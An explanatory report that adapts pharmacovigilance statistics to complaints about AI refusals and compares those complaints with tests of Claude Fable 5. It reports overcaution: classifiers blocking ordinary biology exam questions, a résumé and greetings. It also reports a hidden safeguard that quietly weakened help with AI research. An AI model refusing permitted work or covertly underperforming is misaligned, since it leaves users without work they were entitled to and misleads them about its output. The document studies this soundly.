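The ROR of the refusals is 2.6, the same as the ROR of the complaints, even though the reporting probability varies fourfold across the table. The reporting probabilities don't cancel exactly in the PRR, which is 2.5 for the refusals and 2.4 for the complaints.

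Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002) showed in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* that under-reporting cancels out of the reporting odds ratio (ROR) when it affects the whole database, all reports about one drug, or all reports of one reaction, but not when it is specific to one combination of drug and reaction.

Their example is hair loss. Chemotherapy often causes it, but doctors and patients rarely report it because they accept it as part of treatment. Many people take the antifungal drug terbinafine to improve the look of their nails. It seldom causes hair loss, but when it does, people report it relatively often. Expectations may affect complaints about AI in a similar way. Users might tolerate a children's homework chatbot that refuses questions about sedatives, but complain when a model for pharmacists does the same.

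A combination effect multiplies the ROR directly. If users report biology refusals on Model X three times as readily as the separate factors for model and topic would predict, the ROR is three times too high. (In the formula that van der Heijden and colleagues give, the effect appears as a fourth power, because they spread it evenly over the four cells of the table.)

Analysts therefore have to judge whether a combination effect could plausibly explain the whole score. In Dutch reports from the 1990s, the ROR for the painkiller diclofenac and severe allergic reactions was 10.8. Van der Heijden and colleagues thought it unlikely that reporting habits alone could produce so large a figure. Reporting habits could much more easily explain Model X's 2.6. For example, a complaint button that appeared only beside Model X's biology refusals might produce a score that high.

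Comparing two RORs can sometimes remove even a combination effect. The Dutch researchers studied diuretics, which make the body shed water, and signs of heart failure. The ROR was 1.29 among patients not taking anti-inflammatory painkillers and 3.04 among those who were. Doctors might report heart failure on diuretics unusually often or seldom, but if this bias is the same with or without the painkillers, it distorts both RORs by the same factor. The ratio between the two RORs, 2.35, is then the same for actual reactions as for reports.

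The same reasoning could help evaluate a software update. If Model X's ROR for biology fell from 2.6 to 1.3 after an update, the unusual habits of its biology users could explain the fall only if those habits had changed. The comparison also requires the mix of requests to stay the same.

### What the cancellation costs

Pooling several models weakens the result, because a pool has no single reporting factor. Suppose Models Y and Z each wrongly refuse 10,000 requests. Biology makes up 10% of Y's errors and 2% of Z's, so it makes up 6% of the errors in the pool. If users report 1% of Y's errors and 10% of Z's, regardless of topic, the pool produces 1,100 complaints, and only 30 of them (2.7%) concern biology. Any model compared with this pool would look more than twice as prone to biology errors as it should. Comparing two models on two topics avoids the problem but leaves fewer complaints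 to analyze.

The larger drawback is that these ratios cancel out a model's overall error rate along with its users' reporting habits. If Model X made ten times as many errors on every topic, it would attract 10,000 complaints, 1,200 of them about biology, but its PRR would still be 2.4 and its ROR 2.6. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality to compare the safety of different drugs, and it is no better suited to ranking AI models by how often they wrongly refuse.

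Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) were more optimistic. In *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, they argued that the ROR, unlike the PRR, can estimate relative risk if researchers treat the database as the source for a case-control study and choose the comparison reports carefully. For refusals, researchers would need a control topic, perhaps cooking, on which all the models make errors equally often. Complaints about cooking refusals would then reflect how much people use each model and how readily they complain about it. The ROR for biology against cooking would estimate the ratio of Model X's wrongful refusal rate on biology questions to its rival's.

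That works only if users bring the same mix of biology and cooking to both models and there is no combination effect. It also requires knowing, from evidence other than complaints, that the models make cooking errors equally often. Results in drug safety have been mixed. Cutroneo and colleagues report that disproportionality scores correlate only weakly to moderately with relative risks from trials and other studies, and that those comparisons covered a limited range of reactions.

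### Scores that change while error rates don't

Model X's scores can rise or fall sharply without any change in how often any model makes a mistake. Each row below starts from the original table and changes one thing:

| What happens | Biology complaints about X | Biology complaints about others | PRR | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| A news story triples biology complaints about X | 360 of 1,240 | 450 of 9,000 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
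| X gains 3,000 copyright complaints | 120 of 4,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| Biology complaints about a rival surge | 120 of 1,000 | 2,250 of 10,800 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

In the first case, a newspaper writes about Model X's biology refusals, and readers who had encountered one earlier decide to report it. Drug-safety researchers call this notoriety bias, a form of stimulated reporting. Because it is a combination effect, it raises the ROR, which triples in this case. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend calculating the score separately for successive periods. If the score jumped in the week the story ran, publicity is a likely explanation.

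In the second case, 3,000 people who want song lyrics complain about old copyright refusals on Model X as part of an organised campaign. The number of biology complaints about the model hasn't changed, but their share of the total falls from 12% to 3%. Researchers call this competition bias or masking, because many reports about one reaction can hide another. Reports of well-known reactions, such as bleeding with drugs that prevent blood clots, can have this effect.

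Klein, Scholl and colleagues, in *When More Is Less*, describe concern about the large numbers of reports with little information that arrive through patient support programmes. They used text-mining software on the written accounts for three products in the Netherlands to find reports in which the drug had no causal link to the reaction. Similar software could find copies of a campaign's standard message.

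In the third case, nothing about Model X changes, but a rival, Model Y, gets into the news over biology, and 1,800 more people file biology complaints about it. Biology now makes up about 21% of the complaints about other models, so Model X's 12% looks low. This is also masking, but it is caused by another product instead of another topic.

The usual check for masking is to remove the suspected competitor from the whole database and recalculate. This means leaving out copyright complaints about every model in the case of the copyright campaign, and leaving out Model Y in the case of the rival. Suppose Y had 1,000 complaints before the surge, 50 of them about biology. Removing Y leaves the other models with 8,000 complaints, 400 of them about biology, and Model X's PRR returns to 2.4.

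Without these checks, a PRR of 0.6 does not establish that Model X handles biology better than its rivals do. Cutroneo and colleagues warn against reading a low score as evidence that a drug is safe or protective, since it may reflect under-reporting or masking.

A real improvement can also make a model look worse. *Is it appropriate to conduct a disproportionality analysis* (Noguchi, Tachi and Yoshimura, 2025) points out that the comparison group in these statistics is people who had some other reaction, not people who had none. In the paper's example, low doses of an antibiotic often fail to control an infection, and doctors report the infection as a problem with the drug. Those reports become rarer at higher doses, so any other reaction makes up a larger share of the total. That reaction's score rises with the dose even if the reaction is no more common.

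Similarly, suppose Model X's developer halves the model's errors on everything except biology. Complaints about other topics fall from 880 to 440, while biology complaints stay at 120. The PRR rises from 2.4 to 4.3, even though the model has improved overall and is no worse at biology.

### Confounding by use

Model X's original scores may not need an error in its filter, or any peculiarity in how its users report, to explain them. Suppose that every model wrongly refuses 1% of requests on every topic, and that users everywhere report 1% of those refusals. The only difference is that biologists like Model X:

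| | Biology requests | Other requests | Biology complaints | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1,200,000 | 8,800,000 | 120 | 880 |
| Other models | 4,500,000 | 85,500,000 | 450 | 8,550 |

These complaints are identical to those in the original table. Model X is no more likely than its rivals to wrongly refuse a biology question, but a larger share of its users' questions are about biology. In the three-part formula, the ratio of requests is 2.6 and the other two ratios are 1.

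In medicine, the closest equivalent is confounding by indication, where the illness a drug treats, rather than the drug itself, makes a reaction more likely. For example, doctors prescribe diuretics to people with heart failure, so an association between diuretics and signs of heart failure is expected. In the Dutch reports on diuretics, the ROR for this association was 1.58 across all patients, and its confidence interval excluded 1.

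Developers who know how many requests each model receives on each topic can remove this distortion by dividing the ROR by the ratio of requests, which in the example leaves 1. Outsiders can instead compare Model X with another model that biologists favour. Drug researchers similarly use an active comparator, a drug for the same condition. Hammad and colleagues describe early analyses that linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury. The signal disappeared in an analysis with an active comparator, and later studies suggested that the drugs might protect the kidneys.

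A narrow comparison can hide a real problem, though. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. The signal may show up against the whole database but disappear against other cancer drugs, because many of them damage the heart too. They therefore recommend starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons as additional checks. Similarly, if every model popular with biologists had an overcautious biology filter, comparing those models with one another would show nothing unusual.

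Complaints can also name the wrong product. In medicine, people may blame one drug for a reaction caused by another that doctors often prescribe with it. An AI user may blame Model X for a refusal that came from a filter added by the company behind the app. If that app is popular with biologists, the mistake will raise Model X's biology score.

### How medical researchers misused the method

Disproportionality analysis is cheap and quick because regulators publish their databases, online tools calculate the scores, and researchers usually don't need ethics approval, since the reports are anonymous. *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection* (2024) reports that a search of PubMed, an index of medical papers, found 40 published analyses for 2017 and 180 for 2021, and suggests that this is probably an undercount.

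Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection*, say that more than two-thirds of published disproportionality analyses overinterpreted or misinterpreted their findings. The accompanying explanatory paper puts the figure at almost 75%. Researchers call this "spin". It includes claiming that a drug causes a reaction without dealing with the biases, calculating how common a reaction is from reports alone, and giving doctors advice that the evidence can't support. Some researchers now speak of a "pharmacovigilance syndrome", after the technical name for monitoring drug safety.

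Disproportionality analyses often leave out details that another team would need to repeat or check the work properly. Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 100 analyses in which 78% lacked clear definitions of the cases, the reactions or the comparison group, and 32% didn't state the threshold for a signal. These choices can decide whether a signal appears.

False alarms can spread beyond specialist journals. An early analysis found disproportionately many reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins to lower their cholesterol. The FDA investigated, and later population studies found no increased risk. When many weak papers are published, regulators and companies also have to sort through them and may overlook the few important ones.

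In response, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators wrote a guideline called READUS-PV. They collected 97 suggestions through a survey, voted on them in two online rounds and a final meeting, and generally kept those that at least 80% supported. The checklist has 14 items containing 32 recommendations, plus four items for a paper's abstract. It covers what researchers should report, not how they should do the analysis, and Fusaroli and colleagues say nobody should use it to judge whether a signal is real.

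Hammad and colleagues welcome the guideline but doubt that it will do enough, because nobody had tested whether it reduces false alarms and clear reporting can't supply information that the database lacks. They also object to calling disproportionality analysis a "study design", because the phrase could lead readers to think it has the controls of a proper study. They want regulators, companies and academics to agree on which signals should be published. All four work for Takeda, a drug company with an interest in fewer published alarms, though their criticisms of the method largely match those of the people who wrote the guideline.

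### What a refusal analysis should adopt

All 14 items are relevant to refusal complaints, and five of them would apply with little change. The title, background, objectives and study design (items 1 to 4) should identify the analysis as one of complaints and explain why complaints can answer the question. The discussion of key results (item 11) should separate known problems from new ones. The others need some adaptation:

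| Item | What an analyst of refusal complaints should report |
|---|---|
| 5. Data and preparation | Where the complaints came from, the dates they cover, and how the analyst found duplicates |
| 6. Definitions | What counts as a refusal, including fallbacks, which versions of the model and filter are involved, and how the analyst sorted complaints by topic |
| 7. Statistical methods | The measure, threshold and comparison models, and the checks for publicity, masking and confounding by use |
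| 8. Reports included | How many complaints the analyst removed at each stage, and why |
| 9. Results | All four counts in the table, with intervals, for every pair tested |
| 10. Individual cases | What reviewers found when they compared each complaint with the policy in force at the time |
| 12. Wider relevance | Which users the complaints are likely to represent |
| 13. Limitations | That the scores are not error rates and cannot rank models |
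| 14. Declarations | Funding, links to the developer or its competitors, and access to the data and code |

Item 5 needs particular care because duplicates can be very common. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, which followed the guideline, began with about 21.6 million records from the American drug database and removed nearly 3.4 million duplicates, or 16%. Someone who posts the same screenshot on a forum, on social media and in a complaint form will also create duplicates, and unlike duplicate drug reports, these may not share a case number.

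Items 6 and 7 matter most before the analysis begins. An analyst who tries several topic groupings and sets of rival models can usually find a combination that makes a chosen model look bad. Writing down the choices in advance prevents this. Under the guideline, researchers should report whether they registered a protocol (a public plan of the analysis), but they don't have to have one.

Refusal complaints have an advantage over drug reports on item 10. Drug reports often lack basic details, and the public American data omit the written accounts to protect patients' privacy. A refusal complaint can include the exact prompt and reply, so reviewers can remove refusals that followed the policy and recalculate the scores. They may need to hide personal details before publishing examples.

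*Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports* applied the guideline outside medicine, to complaints about cosmetics. For five of its signals, it checked how concentrated the reports were on a few product names. An analyst of refusals could similarly check how many complaints quote the same prompt. If 90 of Model X's 120 biology complaints repeated one question from a news story, removing them would leave 30 biology complaints out of 910 and lower the PRR from 2.4 to 0.66.

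## How are signals from voluntary reports checked, and how many hold up?

A drug-reaction pair that passes a statistical threshold is only put on a list for investigation. Regulators check the list in stages and discard most of it early.

### From a pattern to a decision

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes the European procedure, which begins with detection. Analysts run statistics on the database, read reports and follow the medical literature. Many coincidences get through at this stage, as do surges in reports caused by publicity.

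Reviewers then check whether the reaction is new. They usually drop a reaction that the drug's official leaflet already lists, unless the reports suggest that it is more frequent or more severe than previously thought. Cutroneo and colleagues explain that this check takes judgement. A leaflet may use "acute kidney injury" to cover subacute injury as well, so a search for "subacute kidney injury" finds nothing and a known reaction looks new. Leaflets also differ between countries and between a brand-name drug and its generic copies.

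Next, reviewers read the individual reports. Suppose they have eleven reports of liver failure on a new antibiotic. Two describe the same patient, three patients had viral hepatitis, and one fell ill before taking the first dose, which leaves six cases. The reviewers also ask whether the patients fell ill after a similar time on the drug, whether reactions were worse at higher doses, whether the drug could plausibly damage the liver, and how many people have taken it.

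If the evidence still looks good enough, the signal is "validated", and a lead reviewer has 30 days to decide whether the European Union's drug safety committee should take it up. A signal that goes forward is misleadingly called "confirmed", which means only that the committee should investigate it, not that the drug has been shown to cause the reaction.

The committee ranks confirmed signals by urgency and assesses them against all available evidence, including trials, laboratory work and patient records. This rules out associations that looked convincing in the reports but had another explanation. The committee can then recommend a new warning or a restriction, ask for more data, or decide that routine monitoring is enough.

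Academic researchers who publish signals often do no checking beyond the statistics. They may have to file a freedom-of-information request to read the written accounts in American reports.

### How many signals survive

The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives figures for the early stages of checking. The agency's staff examined 1,201 potential signals in 2025, about two-thirds from the reporting database and most of the rest from the medical literature. They closed 894 (74.4%) without validating them and sent 33 (2.7%) to the safety committee. They were monitoring or still examining the others.

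National regulators contributed another 27, so the committee considered 60 signals. It recommended changes to the product information for 26 and decided that routine monitoring was enough for 12. One, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a fuller review. The committee was still assessing the other 21 at the end of the year.

Drug companies' own signals were confirmed much less often. Between February 2018 and December 2025, companies taking part in a pilot scheme sent regulators 61 separate notices of signals. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one.

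The American figure is much higher than the European one, but it measures a later stage of the process. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 potential signals that the FDA had found in its reporting system and published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78%) had led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the drug's label. The FDA had already decided that these signals were worth publishing, whereas the European figure of 2.7% is a share of all candidates that got a detailed look.

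Regulatory action also doesn't prove that a signal was right, since a regulator may add a warning as a precaution. The researchers therefore looked for independent support for 82 of the signals, from 2014 and 2015. The FDA had resolved 76 of these, and relevant research existed for 57. At least one published study corroborated the FDA's action in 17 of the 57 cases (30%). The researchers also checked Sentinel, the FDA's active surveillance system, which measures problems in a defined population instead of waiting for reports. Sentinel runs the same query on the records of many health organisations without pooling the patients' data. It had published relevant assessments for only four of the signals, and none corroborated the FDA's action.

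The other 40 signals may still be true. About 70% of the publications the researchers found were reports of single cases or small series, which can't do much to confirm or refute a signal. The researchers suggest that the FDA may have acted on evidence it didn't publish, or that signals need more thorough evaluation.

Signals published by academics are confirmed least often, mainly because researchers rarely follow them up. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) collected 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs, all from disproportionality analyses, and searched for later studies that had tested them. Other papers had cited the original analyses a median of seven times, but none had confirmed any of the reactions. For one of the 56, miscarriage with antiviral drugs, a later study of patient records found no link to poor birth outcomes.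 The search took place in June 2023, so some of the signals had been public for only about two years.

An earlier study by the same group followed 63 published case reports for almost six years. Researchers had never evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported three of the 63.

| Starting point | Number | What counted as surviving | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential signals examined by the European Medicines Agency, 2025 | 1,201 | Reached the safety committee | 33 (2.7%) |
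| Signals considered by the safety committee, 2025 | 60 | Changed the product information by the end of the year | 26 (43%) |
| Notices from drug companies in Europe, 2018–2025 | 61 | Confirmed for investigation | 1 (1.6%) |
| Resolved FDA signals from 2008–2019 | 413 | Led to regulatory action | 322 (78%) |
| Resolved FDA signals from 2014–2015 with relevant research | 57 | A published study corroborated the FDA's action | 17 (30%) |
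| New signals in academic papers, 2017–2021 | 56 | A later study confirmed the reaction | 0 |

None of these percentages is the share of signals that are true. Measuring that share would require testing a random sample of all signals, including those reviewers rejected, against good independent data.

### A bowel obstruction after a vaccine

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in babies. American regulators licensed it on 31 August 1998. By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another and blocks it. Twelve of the 15 fell ill within a week of a dose, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*.

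Babies sometimes develop intussusception without any vaccine, so CDC estimated how many cases to expect by chance. Hospital records from New York showed a normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June. Counting one week after each dose gives roughly 29,000 years of infant life, in which about 15 babies would develop the condition anyway. The reports included only 11 cases within a week of a dose.

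CDC could have cleared the vaccine if the count had been complete, but it knew that VAERS misses many cases, so the true number could have been much higher than 11. The timing was also suspicious, although doctors may be more likely to report an illness that starts three days after a vaccination than one that starts two months after.

CDC was looking for intussusception because it had been more common among vaccinated infants in trials before the vaccine went on sale. It developed in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

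Investigators then looked at groups of children whose size they knew. At Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation in northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infants per year, compared with 45 among children who had never had the vaccine. But the 314 figure was based on one sick baby, and the margin of error ran from a slightly reduced risk to a fiftyfold increase. The rate in Minnesota was similar, at 292, based on three babies.

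The three sources agreed, although none of the evidence was conclusive. On 16 July 1999, CDC recommended suspending the vaccine (*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*). It then ran two large investigations with the FDA and state health departments, which led to an estimate of one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants (CDC, *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*). At that rate, the vaccine would have caused only one or two extra cases among the 10,054 vaccinated infants in the trials, so the trials had little chance of establishing the risk.

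### Heart attacks on a painkiller

Intussusception is rare, easy to recognise on an X-ray, and in this case followed the vaccine within days. Cutroneo and colleagues consider voluntary reports the best source for rare, serious reactions that are often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. Milder reactions can also be distinctive, such as sudden eyelash growth, which has few other explanations. In 2025 the European committee recommended new product information about eyelash growth on the cancer drug afatinib, and about skin reactions around tattoos on a group of other cancer drugs.

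Heart attacks are different because they are common and have many causes. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999, and many of its users were older people with arthritis. If one of them had a heart attack, a doctor had little reason to suspect the drug.

Clinical trials confirmed that the painkiller rofecoxib increased the risk of clotting problems such as heart attacks. In a 2000 trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made rofecoxib, suggested that naproxen might have protected the heart, which couldn't be ruled out without a placebo group. A second trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems occurred in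 1.5 per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than five years on sale.

Rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack, but a doctor with 100 patients taking it would have seen fewer than one extra heart attack a year, among those that would have happened anyway. Reading each case more carefully would not have helped, because a heart attack caused by rofecoxib looks like any other.

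Better data don't always give a clear answer either. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) traces a suspected link between thyroid cancer and the class of drugs that includes semaglutide. The suspicion began with one rare type of thyroid cancer in rodents. A 2011 analysis of voluntary reports then found disproportionately many thyroid cancers, counting all types together. Large studies of patient records have since generally found no increase, but a 2025 analysis that combined trials found 55% higher odds of thyroid cancer in people taking the drugs. People who see doctors more often have more thyroid cancers discovered, which could explain some of the association.

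### Blaming the treatment for a single case

In a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug from the same class, investigators who didn't know which patients were taking a placebo judged that the treatment had caused five deaths. Ueda recounts that three of those five patients had been taking the placebo.

These doctors had access to trial records, which usually contain far more information than voluntary reports. They were wrong about at least three of the five deaths and may have been wrong about the other two. Five deaths are too few to estimate an error rate for such judgements, but they show that a plausible explanation of one patient's death can easily be wrong.

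One way to check whether a drug caused a reaction in a single case is rechallenge, which means giving the drug again after the reaction has stopped to see whether it returns. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* ranks a positive result among the strongest evidence of causation. Doctors seldom try rechallenge because it could seriously hurt the patient. *Correlation versus Causation* examined 226 cases of liver trouble on the painkiller flupirtine and found only 15 rechallenges, most of which happened because patients took the drug again without supervision. The outcome was known for 14, and in 13 of those the liver trouble returned or got worse.

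*Drug induced pancreatitis* collected 713 published cases of an inflamed pancreas that doctors had blamed on a drug. In most cases, doctors did not give the drug again to see whether the illness returned (a test called rechallenge), often for ethical reasons. When they did, it returned in 182 of 190 cases. That 96% probably overstates how often doctors blame the right drug, because they are more likely to retry a drug, and to publish the case, when the result will be interesting.

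### Sending the same request again

Rechallenging a chatbot is usually easy and harmless. A reviewer can send the refused request again, then send it with one word changed. If the chatbot refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" but answers "How do I stop a Python process?", the word "kill" is the likely trigger. A reviewer can test twenty such variations in an afternoon, which a doctor can't do with a patient and slightly different versions of a pill.

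A successful replay proves that the reported refusal is real and still happens, but not that it was an error, because a filter that correctly applies the developer's policy will also refuse the same request every time.

A failed replay proves much less, partly because models choose their words with some randomness. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four levels of temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Another AI model classified each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one verdict over the 20 runs.

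Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick its most likely next word, 5% to 12% of prompts got different verdicts. Some of this variation came from the judge. Two AI judges agreed 89% of the time when labelling the same replies, so it is uncertain how much the model's behavior actually varied.

The inconsistency was concentrated in borderline requests. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen classed a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same verdict. About 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. All the prompts came from collections of harmful requests, so the experiment didn't measure over-refusal. But wrongly refused requests tend to resemble forbidden ones, so replies to them may vary in the same way.

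A reviewer may need to replay a question many times to reproduce a refusal, because a system can refuse it on some attempts and answer it on others. Suppose a system refuses a certain harmless question one time in five. A single replay will get an answer 80% of the time, and five replays will all get answers 33% of the time. The reviewer needs 14 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. If 100,000 people ask that question, about 20,000 will be refused, and a reviewer who tries it once will probably conclude that their complaints are mistaken.

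Other checks fail because the complaint quotes only the last question, when the chatbot may also have read earlier messages, an uploaded file or stored memories about the user. A chatbot might refuse a nurse's question about paracetamol after ten messages about overdoses, but answer the same question in a fresh conversation. Filters such as those on the Fable models check files and stored memory too, so even a user who is willing to share the context may not know which text to supply.

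The system may also have changed since the complaint. Dai and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test on a regular schedule during 2025. GPT-4.1's refusals of material related to Israel rose substantially in August, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. A reviewer who replayed a July complaint about Israel in late August could have found a much worse problem than the user met, and one who replayed a September complaint about medication abortion on an August version would have missed the refusal.

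Normally, only the developer can rerun a request on the exact model and filter that refused it, and only if it has kept both. Publicity can make checking harder, because the developer may fix only the phrase that is being widely shared. A rerun would then get an answer even though similar phrases are still refused.

### One strange refusal, or a few more everywhere

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not print the name "David Mayer". Its replies broke off with an error message, even when users tried to trick it into spelling the name out. People posted their attempts, others repeated them within minutes, and users soon found more names with the same effect, including those of law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. OpenAI fixed the problem within days and said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake.

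Complaints were well suited to finding this fault because it was bizarre, it happened nearly every time, and anyone could check it. A person's name normally attracts no complaints, so even a handful about the same name stood out, much as eyelash growth stands out among reports of drug side effects. Some of the other names may have been blocked deliberately, and testing them again couldn't show whether a block was a mistake or a policy. Turley and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whose name was also blocked, had both publicly objected to false claims that ChatGPT had made about them.

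A slight increase in caution would be much harder to notice. Suppose a model receives 10 million harmless requests a month, spread evenly over 50 topics, and wrongly refuses 0.5% of them. Users report 1% of those refusals, which makes 500 complaints, or 10 for each topic. An update then raises the wrongful refusal rate to 0.6% on every topic, which adds 10,000 wrongful refusals a month. Complaints rise only from 10 to 12 per topic, and a count of 10 often varies by three in either direction by chance.

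The total rises from 500 to 600, which is more than chance would normally explain. But it would rise by the same amount if the filter hadn't changed and users reported 1.2% of wrongful refusals instead of 1%, perhaps after a news story. Disproportionality statistics wouldn't distinguish these causes, because each topic's share of the complaints stays the same. Reading the complaints wouldn't either, because the extra refusals look just like the ones that would have happened anyway, as the extra heart attacks on rofecoxib did.

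The developer could detect the change by running a fixed set of harmless prompts through both versions, but the set would have to be large. With 10,000 typical prompts, the old version would refuse about 50 on average and the new version about 60, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 prompts, the averages would be about 500 and 600, a gap of 100, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 65.

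## What did complaints about AI refusals show when set beside tests?

Claude Fable 5 is a useful case for comparing complaints with tests, because users complained loudly about its refusals in June 2026 and several outsiders measured those refusals at about the same time. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). The company had made the classifiers broad on purpose and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions, and that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer when they did.

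Anthropic suspended the model three days later, after a report that researchers had bypassed its safeguards, so the first wave of complaints came from a very short period of use.

### Biologists, programmers and a résumé

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote on X that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without switching to the weaker model. Software developer Salvatore Sanfilippo, quoted in Reece (2026), objected that the filters were so sensitive they often blocked even medical questions.

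Other users filed reports in the public bug tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One user said that Fable 5 had refused to help edit the résumé of an application security architect, a person who designs software to withstand attack. Another asked Anthropic to allow work on laboratory management software that had nothing to do with research. Files and stored memory can reach the classifiers along with a one-word greeting, which could explain a block on "hello."

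The complaints that reached the press came from a professor, well-known developers and programmers who know how to file a bug report. A teenager whose biology homework triggered a fallback had the same problem but was much less likely to appear in a news story.

### An objection to refusals that nobody could see

The loudest protest was about the hidden safeguard that weakened Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models. Anthropic had disclosed it in one paragraph of the 319-page document released with the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers were attacking the policy on social media within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee,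 imagined the model "becoming a bit dumb" when someone studying Alzheimer's disease needed help with the AI part of their work.

Neyshabur was describing a hypothetical refusal. The critics had learned of the safeguard by reading about it, and few of them could have known whether it had ever affected their own answers. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out, users might have complained about some poor answers, but they would have had no reason to suspect a safeguard. The size of the protest was also a poor measure of the size of the problem, since Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect very little traffic.

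Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible, according to Understanding AI. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation for hiding it. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a developer needs time to make it robust. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests, and Anthropic said this had let it launch quickly with "very few false positives". It apologised and called the decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

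The reversal probably made over-refusal worse. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers. Each false positive would also now come with a notice, so users could complain about it. Complaints about this category could therefore rise after a change that most critics had wanted. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals, an objection to the policy rather than the filter's accuracy.

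### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small independent test. The testers used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They sent each question separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code, asking for only the letter of the answer, and then did the same with Opus 4.8. A program recorded whether each reply was an answer or an error message, so nobody had to judge what counted as a refusal.

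Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | True rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% |

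The blocked questions included one about natural selection among giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore phosphocreatine, an energy store, after hard exercise. Neither answer seems likely to help anyone build a weapon.

The last column of the table gives 95% margins of error, which are wide because a sample of 15 questions is small. A filter that blocked one security question in five would still let 15 in a row through about one time in 28. The margins are also valid only if the 15 questions are a fair sample of their subject. They may not be, because the testers took the first 15 in the file, and neighbouring questions may resemble one another.

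The test shows convincingly that the filter blocked a great deal of ordinary biology. The testers also emphasized that it blocked school biology more often than virology, and concluded that it could not tell teaching from research. But the gap was only four questions, and a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the filter treated the two subjects identically.

The headline figure, 43 of 120 or 36%, depends on which subjects the testers chose. Half the questions were about biology, chemistry or medicine. If the testers had added eight more subjects in which the filter blocked nothing, the figure would have been 18%. They also included virology as an example of what the filter was supposed to catch, yet counted the 11 blocked virology questions as false positives. Without virology, the figure is 32 of 105, or 30%.

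The test results apply to one version of the filter, and the testers warn that Anthropic can change the filter at any time without changing the model. For example, the question "What is protein?" got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article that week.

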